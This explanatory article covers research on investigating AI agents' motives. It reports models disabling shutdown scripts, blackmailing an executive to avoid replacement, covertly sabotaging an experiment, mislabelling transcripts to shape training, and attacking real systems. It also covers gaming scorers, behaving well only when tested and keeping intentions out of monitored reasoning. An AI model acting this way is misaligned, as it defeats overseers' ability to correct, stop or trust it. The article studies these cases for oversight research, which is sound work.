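Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to explain why some models resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut down the computer. A model could make the request and leave its work unfinished, or disable the script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

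Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still disabled the shutdown script in some runs. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when it was also told to accept a shutdown with its task incomplete.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models couldn't tell which instruction took priority, since their operator had also told them to finish the problems. They reran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times per condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

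| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

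The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running should have resisted more when it faced deletion and resisted even after finishing its work. Gemini's chain of thought fits this reading. In the runs where it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or save its progress.

Palisade replied in October 2025 with more forceful instructions. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, it told o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 that they "MUST" allow a shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell but often did not disappear. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the ones they had written. The DeepMind version also told the model to keep requesting problems after the warning, because Gemini sometimes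 thought it should comply by doing nothing. The two teams made what sounds like the same change and got different results, so an investigator should try several wordings before concluding that clarity makes no difference.

Palisade also found that every model it tested resisted shutdown more when warned that it would "never run again". This appears to contradict the DeepMind result, but in that experiment the instructions had already made the priority of shutdown clear. Threats of deletion may matter only when the instructions leave that priority unclear. The effect could reflect a weak preference for survival or role-play learned from fiction, and neither experiment distinguishes between the two.

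An independent repeat supports both teams' main findings. A participant in the December 2025 programme of BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, ran Palisade's code on o4-mini in a one-week project. The model disabled the script in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported from a larger sample. It never did so in 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

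So unclear priorities explain much of the resistance. But a model might also have understood that its operator would dislike the sabotage, and wanted to finish the task so much that only an explicit order could stop it. DeepMind's clarified prompt would stop both that model and a confused one. In both cases the behaviour came from the task in the prompt, so it is poor evidence that the model had a goal of its own. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is also cautious about forecasting from these experiments. It suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could even count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

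### What newer models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models. It inserted requests to stop at various points in recorded sessions of software work and observed how the models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

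Models failed to comply much more often in an earlier version with no signature check. On the command-line tasks, Qwen failed 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 failed 23% of the time. The earlier version also didn't name a trusted operator or remind the model that it could check, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The models may have doubted who had sent the request. Such doubts can be useful, because an agent should ignore stop requests planted in data files. In a test of this, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one.

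If an agent verifies a request to stop and still carries on, doubt about the sender can't explain its behavior. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had verified the request, and the most common reason the models gave was that finishing the task took priority. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. When asked to stop because its budget had nearly run out, Kimi took this as a reason to work faster.

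Like Palisade's agents, these usually seem to be trying to finish what the operator asked for when they resist, but they are far more compliant. Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that an agent with a goal from training might resist more.

### Taking away the operator's goal

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would misbehave without any goal from the operator. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. When the operator also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Most of the models still did so when the researchers removed the goal and told the model that its replacement would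 have the same priorities.

The operator's goal was therefore not necessary for the blackmail, as one would expect if the models had a goal of their own. But the models still faced replacement, and their reasoning varied, so several explanations remain. Some assumed that removing them must be bad for the company, some doubted that the replacement really shared their priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the scenario.

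Those models are now old. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in more recent models and found some. In one simulation, the agent had objected to an experiment that an AI company was about to run on a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 made a covert change, in one run. Many of the others interfered without permission but told the team what they had done.

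### Reversing the benefit

Lynch and colleagues also ran an unusually clean test of whether a model was acting to bring about a consequence. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In the prompt, they told the judge that non-compliant transcripts would be used to train such behaviour out of future models.

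Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that training would discourage the transcripts labelled "compliant". The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, but the error rate fell to 16.7%. With no stated consequence, it was 27.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. A judge that had merely misunderstood the question should have made about the same number of mistakes whatever the stated consequence.

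Clarifying the question also reduced the errors. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview mislabelled only 6.7% of calls, but it now gave no valid label in 75.6% and the correct label in less than a fifth. Most of the Claude judges' invalid responses were deliberate refusals. Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. An investigator who looked only at Mythos Preview's mislabelling rate might have blamed the vague definition for the earlier errors. When a detour disappears in a rerun, the investigator should therefore check what the agent did instead.

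This is among the better evidence that a model has a goal of its own, because nobody had asked these judges to protect other models' refusals. But it applies to a narrow set of cases, since the researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of the same calls, but it might do worse on a subject chosen to elicit the same behaviour from it.

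### Deleting parts of what the agent read

To look for a planted instruction, an investigator can delete parts of the agent's context (everything the model has in front of it when it chooses an action) and see whether the action survives. In the simplest method, called leave-one-out, the investigator removes one passage at a time. The effect of passage i on an action is

effect of i = P(action | whole context) − P(action | context without i)

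Suppose the sales agent opens the contacts in 70% of reruns with its full context, 68% without the product list, and 4% without the supplier's page. The supplier's page is then the likely source of the behavior, and the investigator can search it for a hidden request.

Leave-one-out fails when two passages carry the same request. If the supplier's instruction also appears in an email, deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so neither seems to have an effect. The agent may also have copied the request into its notes. Deleting the page but leaving a note that says "export the contacts next" would wrongly suggest that the page had no effect, so it is safer to restart the agent from before it read the page. Removing a page can also make the agent look for a substitute, so replacing it with a harmless page of the same kind gives a better comparison.

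The method also takes a lot of computation. At 100 runs per passage, a trace with 40 passages needs 4,000 reruns, plus 100 with nothing removed. A method called ContextCite needs fewer reruns because it removes random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's contribution from the results.

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) look for a way to trace actions to their sources without rerunning the original agent. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy an agent was applying or where it got a reservation number. They feed the trace to small open models and measure how sensitive each model's preference for the recorded action is to each earlier step. The question matters because one action can have several sources. For example, an agent might cancel a booking because of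 a policy but get the booking number from the user.

On questions about agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers' full system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that only read the trace. Leave-one-out did worse than the new method with two of the three small models but better with the third, where it ranked the right source first for 45% of the questions, compared with 38% for the new method. These comparisons don't show how well deletion works on the agent under investigation, because the researchers deleted passages from the input of a stand-in.

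Liu and colleagues also define a source by what is visible in the record, so their system is meant to find where a request or fact entered the trace. Finding that point doesn't establish that the request or fact caused the model to act. Because more than a third of the system's answers are wrong, it is most useful for making a shortlist of passages, which the investigator can then test by deleting them and rerunning the real agent.

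### Reruns of Anthropic's hacking incidents

Reruns have already led Anthropic to change its account of its own models. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

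In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote.

Its researchers had cut the transcript at chosen points, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue many times. If Mythos 5 was attacking only because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have deterred it. When the researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet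 stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5 may therefore have required certainty before stopping and treated anything less as permission to continue. This fault differs from an honest mistake, but it doesn't show a separate goal, because the model was still trying to solve the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it acknowledged that the company was real. Adding a genuine-looking registration record made little difference: the model acted against the site in 67% of those reruns, compared with 69% of unedited ones. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read data without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic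 infers that the model had believed it was authorised. That is plausible, but both notices also told the model to stay out, so they would equally have stopped a model that obeyed prohibitions without ever considering whether it was authorised.

In the third case, an unreleased research model went on to attack strangers' systems after its assigned target shut down. The researchers' most informative change was to add an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. In every rerun with that instruction, the model ended the exercise within four turns of finding the target down. A model pursuing access to other people's systems for its own sake would have had no reason to stop.

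When an investigator continues a transcript from the middle, the model's earlier actions remain in it, and the effect of a new instruction can depend on where it is placed. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came between them. Starting from the beginning avoids this problem, but the agent may then never reach the situation the investigator wants to test.

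### METR's framework for investigating motives

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would mainly try to find out what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

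An investigation would establish which models took part and under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for causes, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address its cause.

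Investigators can't answer all of this from transcripts alone, so METR wants them to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

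The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rerun the model responsible for most of it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR review from October, based solely on the company's internal report.

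Anthropic has itself tried to answer METR's question about causes. It found mild versions of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in training, such as arguments that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, but these did not become more common as training went on. It could not identify a single root cause. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of what the model did.

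### Three clean reruns of the sales agent

Scoring the sales agent's detour gave a 41.8% probability that it was only doing the operator's task (A), 8.7% that it was collecting contacts (B) and 49.5% that it had misread the task (C). The investigator now rewrites the request to say that the summary needs only totals by product, and runs the agent three more times. The agent doesn't open the contacts in any of them.

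Suppose that with the clearer wording an agent of type A would still make the detour in 5% of runs, out of ordinary wastefulness. Type B would make it in 70%, and type C in 10%, because the new wording removes most of the misunderstanding. The probabilities of three clean runs are then

A: 0.95³ = 0.857

B: 0.30³ = 0.027

C: 0.90³ = 0.729

By Bayes' rule, B falls from 8.7% to 0.3%, and A and C end up at about 50% each. The reruns can hardly separate A from C, because both predict few detours once the wording is clear. To tell them apart, the investigator also needs to rerun the original wording, which should bring the detour back if the agent had misread it.

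The calculation assumes that an agent of type B behaves in a rerun as it would at work. But it might notice that the database is a copy, or that someone has asked for the same summary three times. Suppose it has an even chance of recognising the reruns as a test, and that if it does, it behaves well throughout. The probability of three clean runs from such an agent is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.514

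| Goal | Before the reruns | After three clean reruns | If B may recognise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the operator's task | 41.8% | 49.7% | 46.9% |
| B: collecting contacts | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| C: a misread task | 49.5% | 50.0% | 47.2% |

B now falls only to 5.9%, and further reruns of the same kind raise it again. After ten clean runs it would be 9.3%, higher than before the first. Honest agents occasionally open the wrong table by mistake, so a long record without such mistakes starts to suggest that the agent knows it is being watched. If the agent instead had an even chance of recognising each run separately, three clean runs would reduce B to 3.2%, and more would keep reducing it. Varying the date, the data and the wording between reruns is therefore worthwhile, because it keeps a single clue from giving away every run.

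### How often models recognise a test

Models vary greatly in how often they write that they suspect a test. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. No other company's model did so in more than two. These figures are minimums, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Recognising a test can make a model's behaviour better or worse. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage was covert about as often whether or not it voiced suspicion, in seven of the 12 runs where it did and four of the eight where it didn't. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, recognition seems to have made behaviour worse. Claude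 Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the result may be weak evidence of how they would treat real systems.

Reruns can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is at work. An agent that thinks the test is an inspection has reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is a game may do things it would avoid at work. The sales agent's reruns look more like an inspection, so the example treats recognising the test as a reason for good behaviour.

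Tests built from real work are harder to spot. Biyani and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Standard benchmark tasks with a shutdown request averaged 0.95 or higher out of 1. Recorded developer sessions with the same kind of request averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the raters gave to genuine use. The average fell from 0.85 when the request came near the start of a session to 0.74 when it came near the end. The newer models under test may be better than the two raters at noticing an evaluation.

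## How accurately people and models read traces

People and models make mistakes when they read traces. Researchers can measure those mistakes only when they already know the right answer, and they seldom know an agent's real motive. They therefore test readers on substitutes, such as essays whose writers were assigned a side or simulated agents whose goals the researchers chose.

### Crediting a writer with an assigned opinion

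Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students to read a short exam answer that either defended or attacked Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude. Some students saw an exam question that let the writer pick a side, and others saw one that dictated the side. All the students then predicted how far the writer would agree with ten statements, which gave a score from 10 (firmly against Castro) to 70 (firmly in favour).

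| | Essay defended Castro | Essay attacked Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The question dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap in the second row would have been close to zero if readers had treated the dictated essays as uninformative, but knowing about the instruction only halved it.

The students might have missed the instruction or doubted it, so Jones and Harris repeated the experiment with debate speeches and asked readers how much choice the writer had. Readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech answered about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood. The gap still only halved, from 34.8 points to 17.6. Having readers first write an assigned speech of their own had no systematic effect. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, gave the same result even though listeners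 knew that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments.

An agent's operator plays the same role as the examiner. Suppose an investigator finds a standing instruction telling the sales agent to keep a copy of the customer contacts, but still has the impression that the agent likes collecting personal data. The investigator has attributed the operator's goal to the agent. The students made this mistake even though they could see the instruction, and an investigator may never find it.

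Jones and Harris suspected that readers thought the writer held the opinion because they found it hard to believe that someone without it had come up with the arguments. This clue is almost worthless with a language model, which can argue fluently for either side.

Readers also disagreed most about the writer who had been told to defend Castro. The standard deviation of their estimates was about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other conditions. Some readers apparently gave most weight to the essay and others to the instruction. One reader's opinion is therefore weak evidence of an agent's motive when the agent does something unusual on instruction.

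Half-hearted obedience is more informative. In the second experiment, some writers wrote a balanced speech despite being told to take one side. Readers scored them at about 40 if they had been told to attack Castro and 33 if they had been told to defend him, so readers inferred some resistance to the order. Likewise, an agent gives a reader some evidence of its intent when it carries out only part of a clear instruction that it could easily have completed.

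### When the inference is reasonable

*The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015) argues that readers should ignore an assigned essay as evidence of the writer's views only if the assignment would have made anyone write it. Assignments are rarely that powerful. In one experiment the paper cites, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy.

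Their model combines the pressure of the situation, s, with the writer's own disposition, d:

P(writes the assigned essay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

Positive numbers make writing the essay more likely, and negative numbers make it less likely. Walker and colleagues set s = 2 for an assignment, so a neutral writer (d = 0) complies 88% of the time. A fierce opponent of Castro with d = −3 would write the pro-Castro essay only 27% of the time, and a mild supporter with d = 1 would write it 95% of the time. The finished essay is therefore some evidence that its writer isn't a fierce opponent. When they also assumed that about 70% of people opposed Castro, their ideal reader produced the same pattern of judgements as the students.

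Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, chose these figures themselves because the original study hadn't measured what readers believed about compliance. The fit therefore shows only that the students could have been reasoning well. They point to stronger evidence from Morris and Larrick, who repeated the Castro experiment in 1995 and asked readers how likely various writers were to comply. The readers' conclusions were consistent with their own estimates.

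Readers can make consistent judgments and still be wrong. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, notes that when people judge essays by real writers working under an assignment, their estimates of the writers' beliefs are closer to the views in the essay than to the beliefs the writers report. The most likely explanation is that readers reason sensibly but underestimate how readily people comply.

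The stronger an instruction is, the less an AI agent's obedience reveals about its intent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sales agent has its own interest in the contacts, and the operator has told it to copy them. If every agent with such an interest would obey, and so would 98% of the others, obedience raises the chance to only 1.02%. If just half of the others would obey, perhaps because the request looks improper, obedience raises it to about 2%. Unlike the students judging an imaginary classmate, an investigator can measure the compliance rate by giving the same instruction to other models many times.

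Jennings adds that an obedient act is uninformative about the actor's attitude only if whoever gave the order chose the actor without regard to that attitude. If an operator picks a model because it has a reputation for getting round obstacles, this condition isn't met, and the model's behaviour under orders is a little more informative about the model.

Acting against pressure is much better evidence of motive than going along with it. Walker and colleagues give the example of visitors donating to a museum, using a generosity scale where the average is 0 and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. The estimate of a visitor's generosity rises to only 0.08 after a donation made under heavy pressure to give, to 0.39 after one made under no pressure, and to 0.75 after one made under heavy pressure not to give. By the same reasoning, opening the contacts after the operator has forbidden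 it is far stronger evidence of an interest in them than opening them on request.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Investigators increasingly use language models to read long traces. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simulated agents that stacked blocks, delivered packages or did similar tasks. The models received between 10% and 100% of an agent's actions and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. They scored every goal and returned the one with the highest score, or all the top goals if there was a tie. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

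The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already appeared in the trace. Landmarks are the steps that any agent must take to reach a given goal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the share of the trace seen.

| Reader | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
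| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS's early lead is partly due to the scoring. Given a tenth of the trace, it returned nearly five goals on average, while the landmark program returned 1.3. When the researchers divided the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned, the program led by 39.4% to 27.6%. Given the whole trace, GPT-OSS was slightly ahead, at 94.2% to 89.1%.

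GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified goals no better from the whole trace than from a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the model relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible. An investigator using such a model would get much the same answer however much evidence they gave it.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the tests. GPT-OSS generated roughly six to nine times as much text per problem, so it may have done better by reasoning more, but the study didn't vary the amount of reasoning. Qwen often returned nothing usable.

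The models sometimes gave plausible but false explanations. GPT-4o justified one set of scores by stating that no goal on the list included a certain block, when several did. All the models were overconfident when they had seen little of a trace. After seeing 30% of one trace, GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed the list to four goals but then committed to a wrong one. Even with every action available, it once mistook a finished sequence for an unfinished one. The models also attended less to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first.

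Some of this may be avoidable. The researchers made the models give their scores before explaining them, and they suggest trying the reverse order. An investigator can also shuffle the list of possible explanations for the trace and ask again. If the reader rates "planted instruction" as more probable when it comes first, that change comes from the order of the list, not from the trace.

Newer models may do better. But the test was easier than an investigation, because the true goal was always on the list and every recorded action was accurate.

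### AI analysts and the agents they read

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues worked with messier material. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

One analyst missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts, but it had made the differences up. The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the analysts.

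The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocuous description. The analyst that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the write-up and suggested that it might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

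The analysts accepted the agents' account of their circumstances as an excuse, which is close to the opposite of the students' mistake of giving too little weight to the writer's circumstances. Wijk and colleagues worry that their report may be too charitable as a result, or may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, though nobody could have read the material in the time available. Better prompts helped somewhat. Another sensible precaution would be to use a model from a different developer and show it the actions before the agents' justifications.

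### Readers who agree can share an error

Investigators often use two model readers and take agreement as reassurance, but a second model evidently offers limited protection against error in difficult cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether agents had cheated. The models agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a comparison with human labels that concentrated on difficult cases, each model matched the human label in 19 of 25 usable cases. Where the two models agreed, their verdict matched the human one in 18 of 23. The match rates would presumably be higher for ordinary cases.

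The human labels may be wrong too. For *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people labelled how permissive 100 model responses were, and agreed on 76. A panel of model judges agreed with one of them on 76 and with the other on 90. A model that matches a person 76% of the time may therefore be doing about as well as another person would.

It is better to have a fact to check judgments of a trace against. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), model reviewers judged whether research agents had cheated to raise their scores. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 in one setting and 0.76 in another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also reran every submission on held-out data and compared the new score with the one the agent had reported. For cheats this check missed, the reported score differed from the true score by a median of only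 0.01, compared with 0.08 for those it caught. The check works best on cheating that inflates the score, so reading the trace is still necessary to catch failed or pointless attempts.

### What the chain of thought adds

A reader who sees only actions can miss the reason for them. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), readers who had only a model's final answer were much worse at judging whether a cue in the prompt had influenced it than readers who had the model's reasoning. Looped models pass text through the same layers repeatedly. In several examples, a model that went through more loops gave a shorter answer that no longer mentioned the cue, although its reasoning still did. The researchers don't interpret this as deliberate concealment.

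For other questions, the reasoning hardly matters. *The Profit Alignment Problem* rescored 3,600 trials with the reasoning hidden from its model judges, and 94% of the labels stayed the same. The judges were assessing how permissive a response was, which is mostly visible in the response itself. Similarly, a reader can tell from the action trace whether the sales agent opened the contacts. Why it opened them is more like the question about the cue, where the reasoning matters more.

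The more an agent needed to think, the more we can expect its written reasoning to reveal. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring works only if, when a harmful action requires reasoning, the agent writes incriminating reasoning that a reader can follow. Agents could hardly have planned a break-in lasting several days without writing some of the plan down. But an agent can open a database table without deliberating, so it proves little if its chain of thought doesn't mention the contacts.

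The same work separates readable reasoning from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. By mid-2025 there was good evidence that the two differ. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which hints often changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. It also cites work suggesting that models learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning when developers monitored it to prevent cheating. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer ever penalized the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning.

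Training on a flawed reward can also make a model's reasoning diverge from its behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that were told to stay within a word limit but had learned from their rewards to write more. Their output could reach three times the limit even when their reasoning was mainly about keeping to it. A model that monitored the reasoning judged it consistent with the instructions and did not flag it, though a word count would have shown that the output was too long.

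Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the reader improved detection only a little, raising two measures, each with a maximum of 1, by 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On a task where models had learned to favour answers from a particular model, the stronger reader caught no more cases, because the bias was rarely mentioned in the reasoning.

The two kinds of evidence therefore work best as checks on each other. When the sales agent gives a motive in its reasoning, the investigator can predict what the agent would do next if that motive were real, and check whether it did. For example, if the agent says it is matching customers' names, the later steps should show it matching some of them.

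### Anecdotes and talk of minds

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to find hidden motives in AI systems. They criticize research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The apes produced some wonderful anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Enthusiasm fell sharply after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Before then, nobody had seriously tested the duller explanation that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

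Summerfield and colleagues criticize the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated mental language. One well-known anecdote is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

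Summerfield and colleagues' point about controls is the most useful to an investigator. Perfect behaviour is the wrong standard of comparison, and so is an ideal planner. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating alarming experiments with a harmless story. If a model also wavers between two desserts when its instructions conflict, a survival instinct isn't needed to explain why it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down.

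Some of this criticism is now out of date. The reruns of shutdown experiments and the test that reversed the consequences of a label both used the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Summerfield and colleagues also complained that researchers wrote elaborate scenarios to draw out bad behaviour, but nobody wrote one for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But their complaint about anecdotes still applies to that case, because AI analysts with a known bias selected many of the striking stories about it.

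The dispute over mental language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object, for instance, to the claim that models "pretend" to share their trainers' aims, because pretending requires a real identity behind the false one, and they doubt that a model has one. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster on stage doesn't show how the actor behaves at home. This is a good reason not to generalise from one scenario to another, but it is less reassuring about the scenario itself, since an agent playing a burglar on a real server does actually break into it.

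In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the Hugging Face investigators, host Dwarkesh Patel raises an objection that readers had made to his own account of the attack. The objection is similar to Summerfield and colleagues', though the interview isn't a reply to them. Cotra accepts that the agents' drives are in many ways alien, but thinks it would be "silly" not to speak of goals and motives, because the agents learned human concepts from human text and further training rewarded them for pursuing goals resourcefully. The agents held several theories about the scorer at once and made backup plans for fooling it.

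Cotra thinks some of the agents' eagerness to join an improvised message board may have been closer to habit than planning, because training seems to have reinforced using such boards. That explanation doesn't fit the attack as a whole, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training.

Patel warns that thinking of AI systems as people can make them seem safer than they are. Patel had found it hard to believe that an AI would commit a serious crime over a test score, since a sensible person would accept the bad mark. Patel and Cotra also think that agents trained together for the good of a group might cooperate far more than people do. Human comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. The attackers barely thought about the people who might be watching them, so a reader looking for a burglar's fear of discovery would have misunderstood them.

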